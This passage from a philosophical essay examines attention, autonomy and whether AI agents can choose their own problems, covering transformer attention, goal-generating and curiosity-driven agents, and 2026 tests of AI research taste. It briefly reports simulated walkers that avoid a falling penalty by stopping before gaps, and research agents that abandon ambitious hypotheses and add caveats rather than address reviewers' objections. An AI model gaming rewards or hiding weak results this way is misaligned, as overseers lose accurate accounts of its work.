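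Wu uses "bias" for any internal factor that explains why one action is selected over others. An intention is a bias, so someone who means to practise free kicks will pick the football. Habit is another, so a driver who has decided to turn left for milk may turn right at the lights because that is the way home. The driver has acted on something they attended to, but it was not what the errand required.

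Most attention is automatic. In the blog post *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu estimates that visual attention shifts up to 10,000 times an hour, and people notice almost none of these shifts. Training can change where they go. When people without medical training search a chest X-ray for signs of disease, they look at conspicuous but harmless features, while an expert's eyes go to the anomaly. The expert intends to find whatever is wrong but doesn't plan each eye movement.

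*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) objects that this theory treats every intentional action as a choice among several causally possible ones, although causes make some intentional actions inevitable. The objection would apply to any robot with a deterministic program, since only one of its fifty options is causally possible. It seems better to count as options whatever the robot would do if its internal state were different. The robot then still faces the problem, and its program helps solve it.

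### The argument from attention to autonomy

Montemayor makes larger claims for attention, which amount to the following argument.

1. To handle problems for itself, an agent has to start a search when there is reason to, select what bears on it, inhibit the rest, stop at the right point, and integrate each small routine into a larger project.
2. Attention performs all of these functions.
3. Attending is something the agent does. It doesn't merely happen to the agent, and nobody else does it on the agent's behalf.
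4. So when an agent succeeds through attention, the success belongs to the agent and is not due to luck or outside control.
5. An agent that satisfies its own needs in this way has cognitive autonomy.
6. Starting a search well includes identifying which problems are more important than others. So attention also grounds the choice of problems.

Shopping for fruit involves most of these functions. A shopper first looks for the right colour, ignores the soap on the next shelf, notices that some of the fruit is glossier, and stops at a good piece even though a better one may be at the bottom of the pile. Meanwhile, the shopper keeps track of the time, the rest of the list and what is for dinner. Montemayor calls these abilities virtues, in the old sense of excellences, because they make someone reliably good at many tasks.

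The third premise faces a dilemma, which Henry poses in *Attention as Selection for Action*, a reply to Wu's paper of the same main title. If attending is itself an action, it must solve a selection problem of its own, which would take a further act of attending, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent plays no part in it. Wu's later statement that attention is "part of action, not an extra ingredient" may offer a way out. On this view, the shopper attends to the pear by letting it guide the hand, which is part of reaching for it, so no earlier act of attending is needed.

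That saves the premise but makes "the agent's own doing" an easy condition to meet. The driver who turned for home did so herself, even though she meant to turn left. Similarly, in several experiments, racial bias led people to mistake hand tools for guns, and Montemayor holds such people responsible because their attention was under their own implicit control. An act of attention can therefore belong to an agent who neither chose it nor would approve of it.

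This is enough to support the fourth premise, which is about credit for solving a problem, but not the sixth, which is about choosing one. For example, a proofreader starts, selects, inhibits, stops and integrates all day. She skips the arguments, catches a misspelt name, and remembers that it was spelt differently ninety pages earlier. She deserves credit for the clean text, even though the publisher chose which book she would work on.

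### Attention that an agent can control

Bello and Bridewell (2017) require more than Montemayor does. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, they ask what would make an artificial agent accountable for its actions, and they distinguish three levels of control.

- A thermostat has the lowest level. It maps a fixed set of conditions to a fixed set of responses and has no use for attention.
- A deer at a stream has more. It is thirsty but smells a bear, and whether it drinks or runs depends partly on which of these draws its attention and on how far away the forest is. An agent at this level can consider what might happen before it acts.
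- A person can also compare possible actions with explicit norms, or rules about what one ought to do, and stay committed to a choice in spite of distractions.

A hungry man who has forgotten his wallet could take a sandwich from a shop counter. If he applies a norm against stealing, he has to work out whether it covers this sandwich and whether he has permission to take it, and he may think of asking to pay later. Each step requires him to direct his attention. Keeping a commitment also requires attention. Someone who has decided to eat healthily but doesn't pay attention to where she is going may end up in a café that sells only doughnuts. If she knows how temptation affects her, she can choose another street.

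Bello and Bridewell list six features that together give a system a rich capacity for attention. Its attention is limited and selective, can turn inward or outward, and can be captured or deliberately directed. It also favours some mental processing over the rest, and helps to integrate mental processing and to make information consciously accessible. They illustrate the last feature with the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who, while asleep, drove to his in-laws' house, took a knife from the kitchen and killed his mother-in-law. The court acquitted him. He must have selected the road and the knife to act on them, so by Wu's standard he was attending. Bello and Bridewell say that he was unaware of what he was doing and so could not veto it.

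Bello and Bridewell's account comes closer to problem selection than Montemayor's in one respect. A thermostat-like agent minimises costs because its designers built it that way, but an agent at the highest level represents "keep costs down" as a norm that it can weigh against others and sometimes break. When such an agent receives an instruction, they say, "it can choose to do otherwise". If the greenhouse robot represented its tomato yield target as a norm, it could at least ask whether the target applied today. It would still need another norm to weigh against yield, and the theory doesn't explain where an agent's norms come from.

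Current language model agents have some of these abilities. They can read a rule against spraying while bees are flying, work out whether it covers a closed greenhouse, and write themselves a to-do list to stay on task. Whether their written notes make information "accessible" in the required sense is debatable, but Bello and Bridewell hope that an informational version of awareness, which does not require feelings, would be enough for accountability.

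### What a transformer computes

The transformer, the type of network behind large language models, contains an operation that engineers also call attention. Montemayor thinks the name is a mistake. It is an example of what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, the habit of labelling programs with words from psychology, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since listed among the fallacies of AI research. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, gave the operation its standard form in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

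$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then computes three shorter lists from each one, using multipliers it learned in training.

- The query (a row of Q) represents what this token is looking for in other tokens.
- The key (a row of K) represents what this token offers to others.
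- The value (a row of V) is the information that this token passes on.
- *d* with a subscript *k* is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large.
- Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

Suppose the robot's log contains three tokens, "pump", "leaked" and "it", and the model is processing "it". Let the query for "it" be the invented vector (2, 1, 0, 0). For each key, the model multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the products. Each key has four entries, so the model then divides each sum by 2, the square root of four.

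| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pump | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| leaked | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is the average of the values, weighted by the fifth column, or about (6.7, 2.4). If the first entry stood for equipment and the second for faults, the model would now represent "it" mainly as equipment. In a real model, the lists are much longer and single entries seldom have such clear meanings. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and the model passes its results through dozens of layers.

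| Function | In a person | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Begins when something bears on a need or a task | Runs for every token whenever the model runs |
| Selecting | Picks a target to guide a response | Weights tokens by how well their keys match the query |
| Inhibiting | Suppresses what is irrelevant | Makes weights small but not zero |
| Stopping | Ends a search when the result is good enough | Ends after a fixed calculation |
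| Integrating | Fits small routines into a larger project | Blends information from different tokens |
| Identifying important problems | Depends on what matters to the person | Has no counterpart |

Inhibition shows how loosely a model's attention resembles a person's. A person can stop listening, but an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so it can't ignore everything even when nothing in the text is relevant. Trained models often put the surplus weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Zihan Qiu and colleagues found that nearly half of the weight in one model went there. When they added a gate that could shut off a head's output, the share fell to about 5 per cent.

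Still, it may be better to compare a person's attention with what a whole language model agent does than with the formula. Wu distinguishes what a person selects from what a neuron in the person selects, and a transformer head is more like the neuron. A language model agent may open one file out of a thousand, edit the faulty line and stop when the tests pass, which includes the starting and stopping that the formula lacks. According to Wu, an agent needs only inputs, outputs and biases that settle which go together in order to attend. By that standard the language model agent attends, provided that it really is an agent, and so does a greenhouse robot that turns from the van to the dripping pipe.

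### Finding what is relevant

Montemayor argues that AI lacks attention and that its mistakes show this. The examples in the 2023 book date from the time of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, or earlier. When asked how far the Mexican border is from San Diego, the question-answering program WolframAlpha ignored the word "border" and gave 1,144 miles, the distance to the centre of Mexico. Another program, which Janelle Shane trained on pictures from a television baking contest, produced images of bread with hair and of eyes without faces.

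Montemayor also cites *Psychlab* (2018), in which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave an artificial agent visual tests that psychologists had designed for people, such as tracking several moving objects at once. According to Montemayor, the agent did poorly on all of them, although insects manage comparable tasks. Leibo and colleagues reported that it improved considerably when they gave it vision modelled on the human eye, sharp at the centre and blurred around it, so its poor results were due partly to its vision.

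Later models overcame these failures but had subtler ones. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 99.3 per cent with short texts but 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores. The models were much better at matching words than at noticing that a sentence mattered for some other reason.

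Models have improved a great deal since then. They complete half of the day-long tasks in METR's tests, which they could hardly do without recognizing which files, error messages and earlier decisions are relevant. The claim that AI can't pick out what is relevant in context is no longer a credible description of how models perform.

Montemayor also objects that AI systems are not satisfying needs of their own when they select information, because their "motivations" come entirely from people. Better performance doesn't answer this objection. The tests support it in one respect, since people set the problems. In NoLiMa, the experimenters' question made the sentence about Yuki relevant, and in METR's tests, the assigned task determines which files matter. Both measure how well a model finds what is relevant to a given problem, so a model could get perfect scores on either without ever finding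 a problem that nobody had mentioned.

### Attention without feeling

Montemayor argues that attention does not require feelings, so lacking them would not by itself prevent an AGI from having attention. The argument uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the painfulness of a burn. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. Montemayor regards access consciousness as a form of attention that can occur without any feeling.

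The evidence comes from cases in which people select information and act on it without noticing. In an experiment Wu describes, people pointed at a target that jumped while their eyes were moving. They didn't see it jump, but they pointed to the right place. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often locate objects there. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that a cue could direct one such patient's attention within his blind area and speed up his responses. Montemayor adds that even complex inference can go on without awareness, since speakers follow rules of grammar that take linguists years to spell out.

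Montemayor concludes that an AGI could be an epistemic agent, meaning one that forms beliefs, draws inferences and deserves credit for getting things right. It could not be a fully autonomous moral agent, because morality depends on empathy, and empathy depends on emotions that living bodies feel. In this view, a machine that simulates intelligence may really be intelligent, but it does not have the emotions it simulates. An autopilot can follow a rule about passengers' comfort, whereas a human pilot understands from her own needs why a sick passenger matters more than a thrill-seeker. A machine that imitated sympathy well could also manipulate people who believed it shared their values.

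In the doctoral thesis *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that felt states, such as hunger and pleasure, are integral to the autonomy of every general intelligence we know of. A hungry person sees an apple, remembers enjoying apples and eats it. A robot might fetch the same apple and extract energy from it, but its designer decided what counts as an apple, why the robot should want one and how to get it. On Kyambadde's account, felt states determine these things for the person. They give mental processing its meaning and let the person control an action in a way that earns them credit for it.

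The robot in the comparison has no feelings, and its designer has also settled everything in advance, so we can't tell from the example which of these deprives it of autonomy. A better test would be a robot that felt nothing but had learned for itself what apples are good for and looked for them when its energy ran low. Homeostatic learning agents are already something like this. The appeal to known cases is also weak, because every known general intelligence has had a metabolism and parents as well as feelings.

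Kyambadde asks engineers to reproduce what felt states do, but doesn't insist that machines feel, and grants that human-like experience may depend on the chemistry of the brain. The thesis is therefore compatible with much of what Montemayor says about epistemic agents. Both accounts require something inside the system to make one thing matter more than another, and they differ mainly on how large a part feelings play in this in people.

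Blindsight suggests that feeling, or something that usually goes with it, matters for taking up problems. Patients respond well when an experimenter tells them to guess, but a thirsty patient will not spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Their unconscious attention works on problems that someone else poses. The missing feeling may not be the reason, because such patients also lack access consciousness, as Block pointed out in 1995. They can't use the information freely in reasoning. If access is what matters, a machine might have it without feeling anything. That would fit Bello and Bridewell's demand for awareness in an informational sense.

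### Where the standard of importance comes from

Montemayor defines attention as the capacity to track information relevant to satisfying an agent's needs, and holds that a hierarchy of needs gives attention its structure. But in the argument from attention to autonomy, attention also identifies which problems are important. If "important" means important for the agent's needs, attention applies a standard that those needs have already set. A thirsty animal attends to the sound of water because it needs to drink, and attending to the sound doesn't create that need.

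For living things, the account is not viciously circular, because their needs come from their bodies, not from attention. Attention connects an animal's thirst to a particular stream and a particular way of reaching it. Montemayor can say that autonomy requires both, since an agent would be helpless without attention and have nothing to look for without needs. But then attention isn't an alternative to needs as the source of an agent's problems.

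This circularity is harder to avoid for a machine that isn't alive. Montemayor allows that an AGI can need accurate representations and says that attention satisfies this need, but a need for accuracy gives little guidance about where to look. The greenhouse robot could form an accurate belief about the number of leaves on every tomato plant, or about why the bumblebees die in August. Only the second seems worth the trouble, but either would meet the need for accuracy. If the robot should attend to what is relevant, and "relevant" means whatever serves its need to represent relevant things, then no subject has priority over any other.

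Montemayor mentions a need for novelty, which would lead the robot to favour the bees once it had counted a few hundred leaves. Attention to shared objects also helps people arrive at shared values, so an AGI might learn what matters from the people it worked with. In both cases, the standard for what matters comes from something other than attention.

Attention may still affect the standard over time. The radiologist's eyes go to a tumour because years of looking have changed what stands out to her, and some of what stands out may interest her for its own sake. A gardener who stops once to look at a dead bee is a little more likely to notice the next one. After a few summers she may know enough about bees to notice a puzzle that a visitor would miss, and she may care about solving it. Attention didn't supply the curiosity or concern that made her stop the first time, but it helped turn a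 passing interest into a lasting one. A robot whose past searches altered its later ones could develop in a similar way, if something other than the harvest made it stop at the first bee.

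## How machines generate new problems

Engineers have built several mechanisms that could make the greenhouse robot stop at the first dead bee. Each one uses information, such as a failed prediction or a record of past attempts, to generate a goal that nobody specifically gave the robot.

### Goals from surprises and motivations

An ordinary planning program takes a goal, works out the steps and makes a new plan if a step fails, but it keeps the same goal throughout. Research on goal reasoning tries to let programs change the goal as well. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010), Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described ARTUE, a program that commanded simulated ships. ARTUE repeated four steps:

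1. It compared what it observed with what its plan had led it to expect.
2. If the two differed, it looked for an explanation, such as an enemy it had not seen.
3. It checked the explanation against a set of rules that linked kinds of situation to kinds of goal, and formed any goal that the rules called for.
4. It compared the new goals with its current one and pursued the most pressing.

Suppose the greenhouse robot worked this way, and its model predicted sixty bumblebees in flight on an August morning. It counts nine, attributes the shortfall to the heat around the nest box, and applies a rule about cooling overheated animals. It now has the goal of cooling the bees, which nobody mentioned that day. But an engineer had to include bees in the model and write the rule about animals. If the model covered only tomatoes, the bees' deaths would not contradict any of its predictions.

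Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno made motivation the source of new goals in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995). They defined an agent as an object with goals and an autonomous agent as an agent that also has motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can lead it to form goals. A cup is therefore an agent while someone uses it to hold tea, because it serves that person's goal, but it isn't autonomous because it can't produce goals itself. An autonomous agent has a library of possible goals and motivations whose strength varies with the circumstances. It works out which goal in the library would best serve its motivations at that moment and adopts it. A robot with motivations for tidiness and knowledge might sweep until the floor was clean and then, as its motivation for knowledge grew, adopt the goal "inspect the nest box" from its library.

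The designer supplies both the motivations and the library of goals, so the robot only decides when to pursue each goal. That is enough for autonomy in Covrigaru and Lindsay's view, which doesn't require an agent to create new goals. But it is a weak form of problem generation, since every problem was in the library before the robot was switched on.

### Practising whatever improves fastest

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and colleagues study agents that set their own goals and practise them without any outside task. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent usually learns by reinforcement, but its reward on each attempt depends on whether it reached the goal it picked. It can't pick at random from thousands of goals, because it would spend most of its time on things it could already do or would never be able to do.

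A common solution is to favour goals with high learning progress, which is the rate at which the agent is getting better at them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as follows:

$$\mathrm{LP}(g)=P_{t+k}(g)-P_t(g)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ALP}(g)=\big|\,C_t(g)-C_{t-N}(g)\,\big|$$

- *g* is a goal, and P is the probability that the agent will reach it after *t* episodes of training.
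- *k* is a number of further attempts at the goal, so LP is the improvement they would bring.
- C is the agent's estimate of P, and *N* is how many updates back the earlier estimate lies.
- ALP, or absolute learning progress, is the size of the recent change. The agent uses it as a substitute for LP, because it can't know in advance how much it will improve.

Suppose the greenhouse robot has three goals and chooses among them in proportion to their ALP.

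| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | ALP | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug into the charging dock (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Lift the full water tank (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Thread a stem through a support ring (improving) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 90% |

The robot will spend most of its time on the stems until it masters them, and then their ALP will fall too. Gaven and colleagues also make their agent choose goals completely at random in some episodes, eventually a fifth of them, in case an apparently hopeless goal has become possible. With that change, the water tank gets about 7 per cent of the attempts.

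A robot that preferred goals of medium difficulty could keep guessing coin tosses forever, because it would succeed about half the time, even though its learning progress would be zero. The formula for absolute learning progress (ALP) uses an absolute value so that forgetting counts as well as improvement. If the docking success rate of a robot using this formula fell from 0.97 to 0.60, its ALP would be 0.37, and it would go back to practising.

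Learning progress ranks goals but doesn't produce them. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas and colleagues built an agent that made new goals by recombining sentences. The agent moved around a simulated room of furniture, plants and animals while a simulated partner described what it had done. It then swapped words between these descriptions. After hearing about growing an animal and grasping a plant, for example, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant, which the partner had not described. It also produced nonsensical goals, such as growing a lamp. Colas and colleagues fixed the partner's vocabulary and the method of recombining sentences, but they did not write out each goal.

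### Breeding problems and solvers together

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, breeds obstacle courses together with programs that can cross them. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2019. Each program controls a simulated two-legged walker, and a few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with a flat course and an untrained walker and then repeats this loop:

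1. Copy the courses on which walkers are doing well, and change their numbers slightly.
2. Discard any new course that is too easy or too hard for the existing walkers.
3. Keep the new courses that differ most from earlier ones, and retire the oldest when there are too many.
4. Train each walker on its own course.
5. Try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace any walker that a visitor outperforms.

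POET produced courses that combined wide gaps, tall stumps and rough ground, along with walkers that could cross them. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on these courses, the walkers typically got stuck, for instance by stopping in front of a gap, which avoided the penalty for falling. A curriculum that progressed directly from flat ground to the target course also failed on the hardest courses.

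Moving walkers between courses helps explain the difference. One walker learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knee. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, it soon outperformed the kneeling one. As in novelty search, the indirect route produced a better result. More practice on the flat course alone would probably not have achieved this, because kneeling already worked well there.

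POET starts with a simple course and an untrained walker, and produces a growing collection of problems with solutions. No person designed the individual courses, and some of them would have been hard to design. But Wang and colleagues chose the kinds of obstacle, the limits of difficulty and the measure of novelty, so POET will never set a walker the problem of carrying a parcel or opening a door, however long it runs. The walkers don't choose their problems, and if any part of POET does, it is the program that breeds the courses.

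### Language models as judges of interest

A robot guided by learning progress could learn to stack 31 flowerpots, then 32, then 33, and keep improving without doing anything a person would find worthwhile. Jenny Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in *OMNI* (2023). They gave a language model a list of tasks that an agent already did well and asked which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. The agent then practised the tasks that the model chose and on which the agent was also making progress. In several simulated worlds, this worked better than learning progress alone. The model had learned what counts as interesting from text that people wrote, so OMNI replaced an engineer's rule with a rough average of human opinion.

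MAGELLAN uses a language model to estimate which goals are learnable. The model converts each goal into a list of numbers, from which a small added network estimates the chance of success. Training adjusts both the model and the network to fit the results of recent attempts. Because similar goals get similar representations, one attempt at growing a lion also changes the estimate for growing a tiger. The absolute difference between the current estimate for a goal and the estimate from an older copy of the system gives the learning progress for that goal, even if the agent has never tried it.

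Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world where water grows plants, plants feed herbivores and herbivores feed carnivores. They gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible (such as growing a lion with no water available) and only 0.1 per cent involved growing carnivores. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 per cent success on every type of goal without an expert first sorting the goals into groups. A simpler method learned faster when it was given expert groups. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

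The agent built by Gaven and colleagues chose a sensible order in which to learn goals from a list where four out of five were impossible. But it did not write any of the goals, and the environment determined what counted as success. The researchers also used a small language model and warn against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

Research is a harder test of such judgments, because researchers cannot make 500,000 attempts to find out what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed after discussion. They estimated that one researcher would agree with the others 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At that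 accuracy, a model that filters its own ideas will keep many poor ones.

### Motives without expected reward

Most of these designs rank possible goals by some score and pursue the best. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued that motives can arise without any such score. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he described a mechanism that creates a motive whenever it detects a certain kind of event, much as a puff of air makes a person blink. The agent then tries to achieve something without expecting that doing so will be pleasant or useful.

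Such a mechanism could still evolve. Young animals that chased whatever moved might learn skills that later helped them to hunt, so natural selection would favour the urge to chase. The benefit explains why the species has the urge, but no individual chases things for that benefit. An engineer could similarly build the greenhouse robot so that whenever something that usually moves stops, the robot forms a motive to find out why. It would investigate the bees without predicting that doing so would increase yield, learning or anything else.

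Sloman's robot and a reward-driven robot work differently inside, and an engineer could tell them apart by intervening. A robot that studies bees for a curiosity bonus will stop once the bonus is zero and it has learned this. Sloman's robot has no bonus to remove, so it would continue until someone changed the trigger or another motive took over. A defender of reward might reply that Sloman's robot is rewarded when it finds the answer, but if "reward" just means getting what one was trying to get, this is true of every possible agent, just as some utility function fits any behaviour, and it doesn't conflict with Sloman's claim.

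This makes the account a real alternative to reward-based designs, and ARTUE's rules already work in a similar way. The account is less helpful for deciding which motive should take priority when several arise at once. An agent with many triggers would need a way to decide, and the easiest to build is a score for each motive.

### Choosing experiments for a set problem

AI can now choose experiments better than experts when someone else sets the problem and the measure of success. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model described its experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task under the same conditions, and used the best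 human attempt as the baseline.

Each model's score was a multiplier based on how much computing time it needed to reach the same result as an expert. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

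Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the choice of problems, but they state that TasteVal does not measure that part. They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was absent from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so this finding is not much evidence of a difference between AI and people.

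In a variation on the test that is more relevant to problem selection, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to guess what a good result would be. The models built their own tests almost every time. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring method, so the lower figure doesn't show that people would have done better without it.

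Models do worse when they also have to invent the method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique that would match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human technique brought, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. This test covered a single technique, so it is limited evidence about invention in general.

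Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more to decide. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 for using the model and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The original authors, who knew that an AI had written the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

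These agents started with a question, but they still failed at choosing problems on a smaller scale. New problems keep coming up during research, such as whether a failed test means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak. The agents noticed some of these problems, or reviewers pointed them out, but the agents then worked on easier ones.

### Choosing the research question

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents decide what to study. One or two sentences of the instructions set a broad area, and the agent wrote candidate questions, chose one, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Fujimura counted five runs with the final instructions and reported them all. Each produced a complete paper without research advice from a person. The agents proposed 77 questions in nine fields, including water, food, health and energy, and chose to study topics such as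 how to find small wetlands in satellite data.

The 13 earlier runs are more revealing because Fujimura was still revising the instructions. When the instructions specified computer science as the field, agents chose topics such as data caches and document retrieval. After Fujimura added that "problems of the AI era" were welcome, most of the proposed questions were about AI or tools for it. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 questions were about society. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so the runs were not a controlled experiment, but the shifts are large enough to suggest that the wording about topics influenced what the agents chose.

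In one of the computer science runs, 7 of 15 questions concerned storage, compression and similar matters, the kinds of limit that the instructions placed on the agent's own work. The agent probably took its topics from whatever text it had been given, although a shortage of storage looks a little like a need that gives rise to a problem. Fujimura told later agents not to choose topics this way.

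Agents also kept returning to the same subjects. All five final runs considered the same satellite dataset, and four used it, although no agent could see the others' work. The procedure encouraged this by requiring recent technology and public data. Two AI reviewers from other companies rated the questions on a five-point scale, one averaging 3.2 and the other 3.4. In all but one of their 20 reviews, they thought the study's design made its answer partly predictable.

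Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found similar repetition on a much larger scale. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals' ideas matched those in the papers at about 18 per cent of the baseline rate, and their citations at 26 per cent.

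A low match need not mean poor judgment, because an agent with interests of its own might work on things people had overlooked. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings. Agents were better at finding the problems people worked on than at finding concrete ways to tackle them.

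Agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed research ideas with little variety when told only the research area. Their proposals scored 17 for diversity, on a scale where the human papers on machine learning systems scored 85. The score rose to 53 when Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let the agents see one another's work, so much of the variety depended on outside help.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared political science proposals from 19 models with condensed versions of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Graders who did not know which was which usually preferred the 2026 models' study designs but Snyder's research questions. However, the human graders disagreed about which questions were better, so it is unclear whether the models lack a skill or the standard is too vague for anyone to meet reliably.

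Mathematics has a longer record of machines posing problems. In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that began with about a hundred simple concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but soon ran out of interesting things to do. Lenat attributed this to its rules, which suited the simple concepts it started from but not the new ones it had reached, and to its inability to make new rules.

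Even a simple fixed rule can produce a problem that an expert finds worth solving. Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing in the 1980s, generated problems that were new to mathematicians by proposing inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in its memory and, for at least one of them, set a tighter limit than all its earlier conjectures. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of its conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the largest number of points with no two joined by a line.

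### Whether a fixed rule makes the problems the agent's own

The designs leave different amounts for the machine to settle.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the designer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUE | A plan and observations that contradict it | A goal that responds to the surprise | Rules linking situations to goals |
| Luck and d'Inverno's agents | The current strength of each motivation | A goal from a library | The motivations and the library |
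| MAGELLAN | Results of past attempts | The next goal to practise | The list of goals, the test of success and the preference for progress |
| POET | Existing courses and walkers | New courses, and walkers trained to cross them | The kinds of obstacle, the limits of difficulty and the measure of novelty |
| OMNI | Tasks already mastered | A task that is both interesting and learnable | The choice of language model and the question put to it |
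| Sloman's architecture | An event of a certain kind | A motive to do something about it | The triggers, unless evolution supplied them |
| Graffiti | Stored graphs and earlier conjectures | A new conjecture | The properties to compare and the test for keeping a conjecture |

Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that current agents still depend on outside instructions and can't maintain their own goals for long. Haidemariam holds that such agents increasingly construct and revise their objectives as they work. Fujimura's agents fit both descriptions, because they constructed the question about wetlands but did so only because they were instructed to find a question.

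Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that a tool has only the intelligence of its designer or user, which would make all of these problems the designer's. That seems wrong about who posed them, because Fajtlowicz, who designed Graffiti, had not thought of the inequality that Chung proved until the program printed it. Bruiger's claim is more plausible for the standard used to judge conjectures, since Fajtlowicz decided what would make one worth keeping.

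People don't choose their basic standards of interest either, so a fixed rule from outside can't by itself disqualify a machine as an agent. The rule also doesn't fully determine which problems the machine takes up. Two greenhouse robots with the same preference for learning progress would practise different things if one had spent a year among tomatoes and the other among orchids, so their problems would depend partly on their own histories. That dependence partly meets one of Boden's criteria for autonomy.

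Autotelic agents already develop skills on their own in small worlds, as Montemayor expects an AGI to do. They seek out problems, but nothing bad happens to them if they stop learning, so they lack the needs on which Montemayor's account of autonomy rests.

A robot that follows learning progress might study the bees for weeks while its predictions of their deaths improved. If the predictions stopped improving, it would move on, even if bees were still dying every August, because it chose them only as practice material. A gardener who cared about the bees would see the lack of progress as a reason to try another approach. Sloman's robot would persist longer than the first robot because it wants the answer itself, though it couldn't say why a motionless insect should matter.

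An agent with a fixed rule can therefore still pose its own problems, but the designs built so far are strongest at finding problems and weakest at making the agent care whether anyone solves them. They also don't let the agent change the rule. A robot that chooses what to study by learning progress can switch from bees to wasps whenever it would learn more from wasps, but it can't decide that learning isn't worth the electricity it uses.

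## Whether an agent can change its final goals

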